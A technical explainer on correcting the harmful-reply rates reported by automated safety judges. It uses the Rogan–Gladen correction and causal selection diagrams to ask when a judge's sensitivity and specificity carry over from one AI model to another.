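# Do a Safety Judge's Error Rates Carry Over from One AI Model to Another?

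## What a judge's error rates are and why they are reused

Measuring how often an AI language model gives harmful replies can take thousands of replies, more than people can comfortably read. Developers and outside testers therefore usually use a safety judge, an automated system that labels each reply harmful or harmless. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, describes two kinds. One is a classifier trained only for this task, such as Llama Guard or the classifier that accompanies the HarmBench test set. The other is an ordinary chat model given written grading instructions, which is cheaper and more flexible. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, call language-model judges the only way to evaluate safety at scale, but say that researchers rarely test them beyond checking how well they agree with people on simple, static benchmarks.

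Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to combine. The chatbot replies that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas, and that anyone who has mixed them should open a window and leave the room. A judge that reacts to the mention of toxic gas labels this reply harmful. This label is the verdict, V = 1. A person who reads the reply carefully, under a fixed written rule, labels it harmless because it is an ordinary safety warning. This is the true label, Y = 0. The judge's mistake is called a false alarm. The opposite mistake, labeling a harmful reply harmless, is called a miss.

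A reply's true label depends on the labelling rule. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the unusually explicit rule used by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Human readers give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats dangerous behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry out that behaviour. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. The bleach reply would probably get a 0 on the first scale and a 1 on the second, where 1 is the score for common knowledge. Under a stricter rule the same reply could count as harmful, and the judge's error rates would then be different even though the judge had not changed.

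### Reading the two-by-two table

The numbers below are invented. A model has produced 1,700 replies, and both a judge and a careful human reader have labelled all of them.

| | Judge flags (V = 1) | Judge passes (V = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful (Y = 1) | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Truly harmless (Y = 0) | 78 | 1,482 | 1,560 |
| Total | 204 | 1,496 | 1,700 |

All the basic quantities come from this table.

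| Quantity | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (Se) | share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags | 126 / 140 = 0.90 |
| Specificity (Sp) | share of truly harmless replies that the judge passes | 1,482 / 1,560 = 0.95 |
| Harm rate (π) | true share of replies that are harmful | 140 / 1,700 = 8.2% |
| Flagged rate (p) | share of replies that the judge calls harmful | 204 / 1,700 = 12% |
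| Precision | share of flagged replies that are truly harmful | 126 / 204 = 62% |
| Youden's J | Se + Sp − 1 | 0.85 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated along a row, as the share of replies with the same true label that the judge classified correctly. Precision is calculated down a column, as the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. Youden's J is 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate, which is no better than chance, and 1 for a perfect judge.

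Published error rates need to be read carefully because papers divide by different totals. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6% for a judge that two experts checked on 270 replies. Both are shares of all 270 replies. Together with the judge's precision of 94.4%, they imply that roughly 195 replies were harmful and 75 were harmless. The judge therefore wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless replies, and its sensitivity and specificity were both near 87%. Reading the 3.7% as a share of the harmless replies would wrongly put specificity at 96%.

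Evaluations also differ in which outcome they treat as positive. In the rest of this report, "positive" means harmful, but OpenAI's "not_unsafe" score for its GPT-5.6 models counts acceptable replies. When a paper treats the good outcome as positive, its "sensitivity" is what a safety evaluator would call specificity.

### From the flagged rate to the harm rate

Someone who runs the judge on a fresh batch of replies sees only the bottom row of the first table: 204 flags in 1,700. Those flags have two origins. Harmful replies make up a share π of the batch, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them. Harmless replies make up the remaining 1 − π, and the judge flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

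p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

Collecting the terms in π turns this into p = (Se + Sp − 1)π + (1 − Sp). Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 leaves

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The numerator subtracts the flags that false alarms alone would produce if every reply were harmless, and dividing by J scales up the remainder.

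With sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 and a flagged rate of 12%, the corrected harm rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%, which matches the human count in the table. The raw flagged rate was too high by nearly half. The flagged rate equals the harm rate π when π is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is one third in this example. When π is lower than that, false alarms outnumber misses and the flagged rate is too high; when π is higher, the flagged rate is too low.

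*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the crossing point with an example outside safety. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer reviewers had raised similar criticisms, and estimated the judge's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. Those values put the crossing point at about 20%. Where the judge had found around 20% of pairs similar, the correction changed the result by less than one percentage point. The same correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

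*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula breaks down when J is 0, because the flagged rate is then the same whatever the harm rate. The formula can also give impossible answers. In the example, a flagged rate of 4% gives a harm rate of −1.2%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of replies even when none is harmful. A flagged rate that low can happen by chance in a small batch, but in a large one it means that the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong for these replies.

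Precision behaves differently from the two quantities in the formula. Holding sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95, it depends heavily on how much harm there is to find:

| Harm rate | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 8.2% | 12% | 62% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |

The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row, but false alarms make up more of the flags when fewer replies are harmful. The rows with low harm rates are realistic for everyday traffic. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, a harm rate of about one in 2,100. A judge with the example's error rates would still flag about 5% of such outputs, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity might carry over from one model to another, but precision changes with the harm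 rate. An evaluator therefore cannot multiply one model's flagged rate by the precision found on another unless the two models happen to have the same harm rate.

### How much uncertainty the correction adds

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the current version of the method for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They consider answers that are correct or incorrect, with "correct" as the positive label, but the algebra is the same when the positive label is "harmful". Their main addition to the 1978 formula is a confidence interval suited to how people use these judges.

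The interval has to cover two kinds of sampling error. The judge has labelled only a finite number n of the new replies, so p is uncertain. And sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a calibration set of m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless replies that people have labelled. Before some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected harm rate is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

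If the error rates in the worked example came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled replies, the 95% interval would be about 8.2% plus or minus 5 points. An evaluator who treated sensitivity and specificity as exactly known would report plus or minus 1.8 points, which is far too narrow. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in specificity, because when harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to nearly all replies. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then splitting the remaining labels unevenly between harmful and harmless replies. In this example, their rule would put about 168 of the 200 labels on harmless replies and narrow the interval to about plus or minus 4 points.

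Judging more replies from the new model cannot remove the part of the error that comes from calibration. Lee and colleagues give an illustration with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7, a flagged rate of 30% and an unlimited supply of judged replies. They estimate that an interval less than 0.1 wide would then need about 200 labelled examples. That figure is rough, since their formula gives a width nearer 0.13 for 200 examples split evenly. A medical case from Edwards and colleagues shows how imprecise the corrected rate can be when the calibration set is small. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. The specificity used in the correction came from a validation study that included only 32 people without HIV.

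### How often judges are wrong

This matters because judges are not nearly perfect. Gao tested four of them on 596 replies from the HarmBench validation set, which covers many source models and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Three people had labelled every reply, and Gao took the majority label as the truth, which made about 270 replies (45%) harmful. Gao reports precision and sensitivity; the flagged rates and specificities below are calculated from those figures and the counts.

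| Judge | Flagged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 36% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 8% | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 3% | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The same replies look mostly harmful or almost entirely safe depending on the judge. Some of this spread is specific to this test, because the three chat models are small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and the data set was made to validate the classifier that did best on it. The table is therefore poor evidence about today's strongest judges, but it strongly suggests that a flagged rate means little until someone has checked the judge that produced it.

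Larger and newer set-ups also make errors. Maple and colleagues chose the best of several candidate ensembles of language models for the MLCommons benchmark, and it still missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. They had tuned it to keep misses low, which tends to raise false alarms. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also found more false alarms than misses in an audit of 383 replies to jailbreak prompts. Human readers judged 29.7% of the replies harmful. False alarms made up 25.9% of all replies and misses 0.7%, so the judge flagged about 55%, nearly double the true rate.

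The Rogan–Gladen correction brings the flagged rate of each of Gao's four judges back to 45%, even the rate of 3%. The corrected rate must match the human labels however good or bad the judge is, because the error rates and the flagged rates come from the same 596 replies. The correction is useful only for replies that nobody has labelled, and there it relies on error rates measured on other replies.

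### Why evaluators reuse the rates

When evaluators reuse a judge's error rates, they usually apply them to a different model. People label replies from one model, the calibration model, to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator then applies those rates to a new model, which may be a rival product or the next version of the same one.

Labels are the expensive part of measuring a judge's error rates. The MLCommons team had 859 labelled replies from 12 AI systems, or about 72 per system. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. At 200 labels per model, the eight systems in the final benchmark would have needed 1,600. Lee and colleagues say that people usually label a calibration set in advance and keep it fixed while new test data arrive in batches.

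Models also change faster than labelling projects can comfortably follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated May 4. By August, OpenAI was replacing that model with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the July versions of both remained in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. For the correction, each version counts as a new model, even if its name has not changed.

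Evaluators also reuse error rates because a judge may save nothing if they have to buy fresh labels for every model. In the worked example, 200 human labels on a random sample of the new model's replies would give the harm rate to within about 3.8 points, slightly better than the 4 or 5 points from using them to calibrate the judge. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None of the judges' corrected estimates had a lower variance than human labels alone, though a judge did achieve this on an easier benchmark. The correction is most clearly worthwhile when the labels already exist and can serve many models.

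Sensitivity is an average over one model's harmful replies, and specificity is an average over its harmless ones, so both can change when the judge reads a different model's replies. Reusing the rates also looks harmless because the judge is the same software with the same instructions whichever model it reads.

The MLCommons figures show how much a judge's error rates can differ between the labelled set and the replies it scores. On the labelled set, the judge flagged 37.9% of harmless replies, and harmful ones more often. With those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark replies. Its overall flagged rate was 11.08% on plain prompts and 18.65% under jailbreaks, and the rate for the most successful category of attack was 35.7%. Correcting the overall jailbreak rate with the published error rates gives an impossible harm rate of about −42%. For any judge better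 than chance, the flagged rate cannot be lower than the false-alarm rate, so specificity on the jailbreak replies must have been at least 81%, compared with 62% on the labelled set. With 859 labels, sampling error is an unlikely explanation for so large a gap. Maple and colleagues do not apply the correction, and they warn that the judge's errors may vary across attacks, hazards and systems.

Edwards and colleagues state the general requirement for the Rogan–Gladen correction: sensitivity and specificity must be transportable, meaning that values from one population can be carried over to another. Lee and colleagues assume as much when they show that their estimate stays unbiased under a change in the harm rate, and Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) object that the usual checks on judges overlook differences in style between models. In symbols, with A for the calibration model and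 B for the new one, reuse without adjustment requires

Pr(V = 1 | Y = 1, A) = Pr(V = 1 | Y = 1, B) and Pr(V = 0 | Y = 0, A) = Pr(V = 0 | Y = 0, B).

When do these two equalities hold?

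## Drawing a diagram of what differs between two models

Whether those equalities hold depends on how replies, labels and verdicts are produced. The error rates measured on model A can't show whether the equalities hold, because they would be the same even if model B's replies misled the judge more often. An evaluator has to write down which parts of the process may differ between the two models, then work out whether any of those differences can affect the verdict when the true label is held fixed. Causal diagrams are a notation for doing this.

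### Nodes, arrows and paths

A causal diagram has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A very small one for a judge is

request → reply → verdict.

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. Leaving out a direct arrow from request to verdict means assuming that the verdict would stay the same if the request changed but the reply stayed word for word the same. That assumption is false for many judges, because they read the request too.

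A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. If a path between two variables is open, knowing one can help to predict the other. Whether it is open depends on which variables the evaluator conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a particular value. For example, an evaluator measuring sensitivity conditions on Y = 1, because sensitivity is calculated only from harmful replies.

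In the chain above, requests predict verdicts, since requests about explosives draw more flags than requests about soup. Among cases with exactly the same reply, though, the request predicts nothing further, so conditioning on the middle node has blocked the path. The same happens in a fork such as

true label ← reply → verdict.

Here the human reader and the judge tend to agree because they read the same text, although neither influences the other. Conditioning on the text blocks this path as well.

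A collider, where two arrows meet, works the other way round. Suppose a company sends a reply to human reviewers if the judge flags it or a user complains about it, and suppose that flags and complaints are unrelated among harmless replies. The path

flag → review ← complaint

is then blocked as it stands. But anyone who looks only at the reviewed replies will find that every reply without a complaint has a flag. Conditioning on the common effect has opened the path and made two unrelated things look related.

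*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the general rule for when a set of variables blocks a path. The set blocks the path if one of its variables lies on the path and has an arrow leading out of it along the path. The set also blocks the path if the path contains a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the two are statistically independent given the set, whatever the strength of the arrows. An open path allows dependence but does not guarantee it, because two influences can cancel out.

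### Two populations and what differs between them

Pearl and Bareinboim use these diagrams to decide when a finding from one population applies to another. In their leading example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. The notation do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment themselves, and a star marks quantities that belong to New York. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age z, then

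P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

This formula, called a transport formula, weights the age-specific results from Los Angeles by New York's ages. As an invented example, suppose 80% of treated people under 50 recover, and 50% of those 50 or older do. If 70% of Los Angeles is under 50, treating everyone there gives a recovery rate of 71%. If only 40% of New York is under 50, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 62%.

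The formula works only if the age-specific results are the same in both cities, and a selection diagram shows this assumption. In the underlying theory, each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and some unrecorded background factors. The analyst draws one diagram for both populations and adds a selection node S pointing to any variable whose function or background factors might differ between them. Moving from Los Angeles to New York then means changing the value of S. In the age example, the only selection node points to age. Conditioning on age blocks the route from S to recovery, so the age-specific results carry over.

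Pearl and Bareinboim then change the example so that the researchers have recorded language skill instead of age. Skill tends to rise with age but has no effect on who takes the treatment or on how well it works. Both cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire their skills earlier, so the selection node now points at skill. The treatment has the same effect in both cities overall and at each age, but its effect at each level of skill differs between them.

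Suppose half of each city is under 50 and the recovery rates are the same as before, so 65% would recover in either city if everyone were treated. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people are highly skilled. In New York, 60% of younger people and 80% of older people are. Among the highly skilled, 56% of treated people recover in Los Angeles and 63% in New York, because the highly skilled New Yorkers are younger on average. A researcher might notice that high skill is more common in New York (70% against 50%) and reweight the Los Angeles results by skill, as they would for a difference in age. That would give 61%, but the correct figure is the unadjusted 65%.

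Records of treatment, outcome and skill could look exactly the same as records of treatment, outcome and age, so a researcher needs to know how the variables come about to choose the right formula.

Formally, a causal relation is transportable if one can compute it from observational and experimental data from the source population and observational data from the target population, with the same answer in every model that fits the selection diagram. Direct transport is the special case in which the relation has the same value in both populations, as the overall effect does in the skill example. The age example needs a formula and some information from the target. Pearl and Bareinboim also define a "trivial" case, in which the target's own data are enough.

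### From treatment effects to error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are simpler than treatment effects because they don't involve intervening to make a reply harmful. Sensitivity, for example, is the ordinary conditional probability Pr(V = 1 | Y = 1). According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), Pearl and Bareinboim discussed transporting such purely statistical quantities in 2011, for a target population in which the analyst observes only some of the variables. An evaluator with a new model is in that position, with verdicts on its replies but no true labels.

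S stands for the switch from model A to model B. If conditioning on Y blocks every path from S to V, both equalities required for reuse hold, and the judge's error rates on model A also apply to model B. If any path stays open, the diagram doesn't justify reusing them. The two models' rates might still match by chance, or be close enough for practical purposes, but showing that would require separate evidence.

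In a clinical trial, a selection node that points only at the treatment can be left out of the diagram, because randomisation overrides whatever normally decides who gets treated. Evaluators do not assign the true label Y at random, so a selection node pointing at Y has to stay in.

Transport by formula remains possible when Y alone does not block the paths but Y together with some recorded features F of the reply does. Then

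Pr(V = 1 | Y = 1, B) = Σ_f Pr(V = 1 | Y = 1, f, A) · Pr(f | Y = 1, B).

The weights are the frequencies of each kind of reply among model B's harmful replies. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives a formula of the same form for a drug trial in which the two populations differ in how a biomarker responds to treatment. Its weights are how often each biomarker value occurs among treated people in the target population. The weights for a judge are hard to measure because someone must first find out which of model B's replies are harmful.

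### Building the judge's diagram

*Variable selection for transportability* (2019) draws the diagram for the source population first, then adds selection nodes wherever the target population might differ. For a safety judge, the diagram starts with the request and the model, each with an arrow into the reply. The model is constant while the evaluator looks only at model A. When the evaluator adds model B, the "which model" node becomes a selection node.

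The reply then has one arrow into the true label and another into the verdict. There is no arrow between label and verdict, because the human reader does not see the judge's verdict and the judge does not see the human's label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) contains nearly the same diagram for language-model judges, with the judge's score, marked S, and the human label as parallel measurements of one response. Their diagram also has an arrow from the request to the score, which is needed for any safety judge that reads the request. If the labelling rule requires human readers to take the request into account, the diagram also needs an arrow from the request to the true label.

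A single node for the reply is too coarse to be useful, since the judge and the human reader may respond to different parts of it. Four features cover most of what matters here:

- the topic, such as toxic gas or tax law;
- the harmful content, meaning any material that the labelling rule forbids;
- the severity, or how far that material goes past the line;
- the style, which takes in length, tone and formatting.

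Harmful content and severity have arrows into the true label. Both of these, along with topic and style, may also have arrows into the verdict. The arrow from topic to verdict represents the effect that caused the false alarm in the bleach example. There is also good reason to include an arrow from style to verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found, in a test of general answer quality, that most language-model judges favour formatted text far more than human readers do.

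Leaving out an arrow from style to the true label means judging that style doesn't affect how people assign that label. Careful readers following a written rule should give a curt reply and a chatty one the same label if both contain the same instructions. But if the readers are hurried, or find polite text reassuring, the diagram needs the arrow.

The next step is to ask of each node whether the way it comes about could differ between the two models.

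| Selection node pointing at | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Request | A new mix of requests, such as jailbreak prompts after a calibration on plain questions |
| Harmful content | A changed refusal policy: the new model answers requests that the old one turned down, or the reverse |
| Severity | Greater capability, so that a harmful answer gives more workable help |
| Style | A new way of writing, such as headings and warnings where the old model wrote plain paragraphs |
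| True label | A changed labelling rule, or new readers who apply the old rule differently |
| Verdict | A changed judge, whether or not anyone announced the change |

Topic has no row because the request largely fixes it, although a model that changes the subject when it refuses would need one.

A selection node on a variable means that the way the variable comes about has changed, not just how often each value occurs. Suppose model B gives twice as many harmful replies as model A because users send it worse requests. The node belongs on the request rather than the true label, because readers still label a given reply in the same way. It is hard to tell from results where a node belongs. For example, specificity differs between MLCommons' labelled set and its jailbreak replies, and either a different mix of requests or different ways of answering them could have caused the gap.

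A single decision by a developer can also require several selection nodes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change in training between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The older approach taught a model either to refuse or to comply, while the newer one rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. The newer models refuse outright less often and give more partial answers, and their remaining failures are less severe. An evaluator who calibrated a judge on o3 and applied it to GPT-5 would have to draw selection nodes on harmful content, severity and style.

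Running both models on the same requests removes the first node in the table but leaves the others. Landesberg and Narayan criticise the common habit of checking only whether the prompts have changed, because a new model can write different kinds of responses to the same prompts, and the judge may be biased towards some of them.

### Does the label come before the text or after it?

The diagram so far makes the true label an effect of the reply. There is a respectable alternative that reverses this arrow. On that view the model first decides whether to comply, and the text carries out the decision:

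S → decision → text → verdict,

with the true label standing in for the decision. This is how van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, draws medical diagnosis. The clinic a patient attends affects how likely the disease is, and the disease then produces the symptoms in the same way everywhere. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same reason for assuming that only the frequency of labels changes between settings. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) has an example closer to writing: someone intends to write the digit 7, and the intention produces the image that a computer must later classify.

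Research on refusals partly supports this picture. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that an ordinary chat model has to choose whether to refuse before its first word, since "Sorry" and "Sure" already begin different kinds of reply. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, could usually recognise a refusal from the first few tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). For many prompts, they could predict a refusal from the model's internal state before it produced any tokens.

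The decision is less settled than the diagram suggests, however. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused when always choosing the most likely next token. When they raised the randomness and drew ten replies to each prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that part of the decision happens during the thinking. For one prompt about identity theft, a model that began by "trying to figure out how someone might commit" the crime almost always complied, and one that began by noting that someone was asking about it always refused. The decision comes later in these models but still before the visible reply, so the first diagram needs little change.

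A more serious problem is that the true label is only loosely related to the model's decision to comply, because a model can comply without giving a harmful reply. The chatbot in the bleach example complied with a request, and its reply was harmless. A model can also agree to help with a crime but give useless instructions. Models trained to give partial answers do not make a yes-or-no decision.

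In the second diagram the text comes first, and the label is a human reading of it:

true label ← text → verdict, with S → text.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a test for whether an image is a cause of its label. It is if editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. The paper applies this test to photographs of skin lesions. When the label comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the label, and the disease causes the image. When a dermatologist labels the lesion benign, suspicious or malignant from the photograph, editing the photograph could change the label, so the image causes the label.

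For chatbot replies, the test clearly favors the second diagram. If someone adds a working recipe for a nerve agent to the bleach reply, a careful reader will label it harmful, whatever the model had decided. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from the order of events. If the text exists first and someone annotates it afterwards, the text causes the label. The distinction goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012).

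In one common case, the label does come first. An evaluator short of harmful examples may instruct a model to write a hundred harmful replies and a hundred harmless ones, then label each reply according to the instruction. The arrow then runs from label to text in the calibration set and from text to label in the new model's replies. Selection diagrams assume that both populations share one causal diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim set aside cases where the direction of an arrow differs. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) advises anyone who builds a language data set to record whether the text or the label came first. This would at least make the mismatch visible.

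Because the true label is defined as a careful human reading, the analysis should start from the second diagram. The first diagram approximates it well only when the decision determines nearly everything that the reader and the judge respond to. A model that either gives a stock refusal or answers in full might come close to meeting this condition. Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. Van Amsterdam concedes that a "disease" may itself be an abstraction, and that a diagnosis in practice may combine several effects of an underlying process.

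The choice matters because the label lies on the path between the selection node and the verdict in the first diagram but not in the second. In the second, its role is much like that of language skill in the New York example. The judge responds to the text, not the label, so it can treat two sets of replies with the same label differently if their texts differ.

### Defending a missing selection node

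Leaving a variable without a selection node means assuming that the mechanism behind it is the same for both models. Putting a node on every variable would be the cautious choice, but then nothing could be assumed to be the same, and no finding could carry over from one model to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper does this when it warns of possible distribution shift and then reuses the old error rates.

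An evaluator can remove some nodes through the design of the evaluation. Using the same fixed set of requests for both models removes the node for the request. To remove the node for the true label, the evaluator can have the same readers apply the same written rule to a shuffled batch of replies from both models, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

The verdict may belong in the diagram even when the judge is nominally the same software, because its provider may have changed it without saying so. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure, and explicitly includes changes to a safety classifier. Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial model services over more than four months, which found 37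 suspected changes across 29 of them. All but three involved models with openly published weights, where a customer might expect more stability. Two providers declined to give details when asked, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. These findings do not show that any particular judge has changed, but an evaluator who rents a judge from such a service has no good reason to assume that it has not. Running the judge from a saved copy removes most of the doubt. Failing that, the evaluator can have the judge rescore a stored batch of old replies and compare the verdicts.

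No design removes the nodes on the reply, because replacing model A with model B changes the mechanism that writes the replies. That change is usually the reason for evaluating model B. An evaluator can argue that particular features of the replies have stayed the same, for instance because model B is a lightly adjusted version of model A, but has to make that argument for each feature that affects the verdict.

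All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, suggest in a footnote that algorithms for discovering causal structure might help infer an unknown diagram from data. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, try to do without the diagram. Their method combines a randomised trial in one population with ordinary medical records from another, where both cover the same variables. It searches for a set of background variables, such as age and blood pressure, for which the trial and the records give the same outcome probabilities. For each candidate set, it starts with a 50% prior probability that the set makes the effect both transportable and free of confounding, then updates that probability using the data. If it finds no suitable set, it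 returns no estimate.

The method must assume that two biases do not cancel by accident. It concerns treatment effects, so someone would have to adapt it before using it on error rates. It also requires outcome data from the new population. Lelova and colleagues observe that records from a single population cannot show whether a result will transport. For a safety judge, the outcome data would be replies from model B with both a verdict and a true label, and the evaluator was hoping to avoid paying for those labels.

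## When sensitivity and specificity stay the same

Reusing the judge's error rates requires its sensitivity and specificity to be the same for both models. This holds exactly when, among replies with the same true label, knowing which model wrote a reply does not help predict the verdict. Formally, the verdict V is independent of the model S given the true label Y, where S is either model A or model B. One rate can change without the other. For example, if model B adds safety warnings to its harmless replies but otherwise writes like model A, specificity may change while sensitivity stays the same.

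### Two ways for a rate to carry over

Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of harmful reply, such as plain instructions, hedged instructions and instructions wrapped in a story. Let Se(k) be the share of harmful replies of kind k that the judge flags. For model A,

Se_A = Σ_k Se(k) · Pr(k | Y = 1, A),

and the formula for model B is the same with its own frequencies. Using one Se(k) for both models is safe with a fixed judge if the kinds are narrow enough. At the extreme, each kind is a single request with a single reply. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

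Se_B − Se_A = Σ_k Se(k) · [Pr(k | Y = 1, B) − Pr(k | Y = 1, A)].

Each model's frequencies add up to 1, so the brackets add up to 0. If Se(k) is the same for every kind, the right-hand side is that constant times 0, so sensitivity carries over. It also carries over if the mix of kinds is the same in both models, because every bracket is then 0. In any other case, sensitivity carries over only if the gains and losses happen to cancel. The same steps applied to harmless replies give the result for specificity.

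The first possibility, that every harmful reply is equally easy to judge, is rarer than it sounds. Many judges always give the same verdict to the same text, so they flag any particular reply with probability 0 or 1. For such a judge, all harmful replies are equally easy only if it catches all of them or none. If its sensitivity is 0.90, it catches some and misses others, so some are harder than others. An evaluator can reasonably hope that the hard ones make up the same share of each model's harmful replies. For example, Model B might write more about chemical weapons and less about fraud, but sensitivity would stay the same if the judge caught 90% of the harmful replies on each topic from either model.

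The mix within each label stays the same when only the balance between harmful and harmless replies changes. For example, an evaluator might draw 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies at random from model A's labelled output. This raises the share of harmful replies to 50%, but the harmful ones are still a fair sample of model A's harmful replies, so the measured sensitivity is right for model A. It is much harder to argue that a different model's harmful replies are a fair sample of model A's.

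Epidemiologists identified the same two conditions when they tried to save money by reusing old validation studies. *Leveraging External Validation Data* (Ross, Cole and colleagues, 2024) warns that error rates are not immediately transportable when the errors depend on some characteristic of the people studied and that characteristic is distributed differently in the new sample. If only one of these conditions holds, the error rates still carry over.

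### What "same judge, same prompt" guarantees

When the condition holds, the Rogan–Gladen correction works at any harm rate, because model A's harm rate appears nowhere in the formula.

Lee and colleagues claim that the correction stays unbiased under distribution shift, when the calibration data differ from the data under evaluation. They separate how often each true label occurs from how the judge behaves given the true label. They expect the label frequencies to differ, because people assemble calibration sets to study a judge's errors, while test data come from realistic use. Their claim depends on the assumption that the judge's behaviour given the true label stays the same.

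If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the correction can recover the true rate even when the calibration data has a different rate, which the other methods cannot do. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues fixed the true rate in the new data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. The table shows each method's average estimate when the calibration rate is 25%, calculated for a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the values in their other simulations.

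| Method | What has to be the same in both data sets | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Report the raw flagged rate | Nothing, but false alarms and misses must balance | 60% |
| Reuse the harm rate found by people in the calibration set | The harm rate | 25% |
| Add to the flagged rate the average gap between human labels and verdicts (used in prediction-powered inference) | The average gap | 40% |
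| Reuse the share of harmful replies among flagged and among passed replies | The true label's probability given the verdict | 32% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | The verdict's probability given the true label | 50% |

The simulation gives the judge the same sensitivity and specificity in both data sets, so it can't show whether a real judge keeps its error rates. Lee and colleagues instead support the assumption of equal error rates by arguing that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompting strategy for both data sets. They call the assumption mild and realistic.

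The reason they give supports a different assumption. Using the same judge with the same instructions ensures that the same text gets the same verdict, or the same chance of a flag if the judge is random, but not that the judge makes the same share of mistakes on two different collections of texts. Suppose a judge always flags replies containing the word "explosive" and no others. If model A uses the word in 90% of its harmful replies about bombs, the judge's sensitivity on those replies is 0.90. If model B often writes "energetic material" instead and uses "explosive" in only 40% of its harmful replies about bombs, the sensitivity is 0.40.

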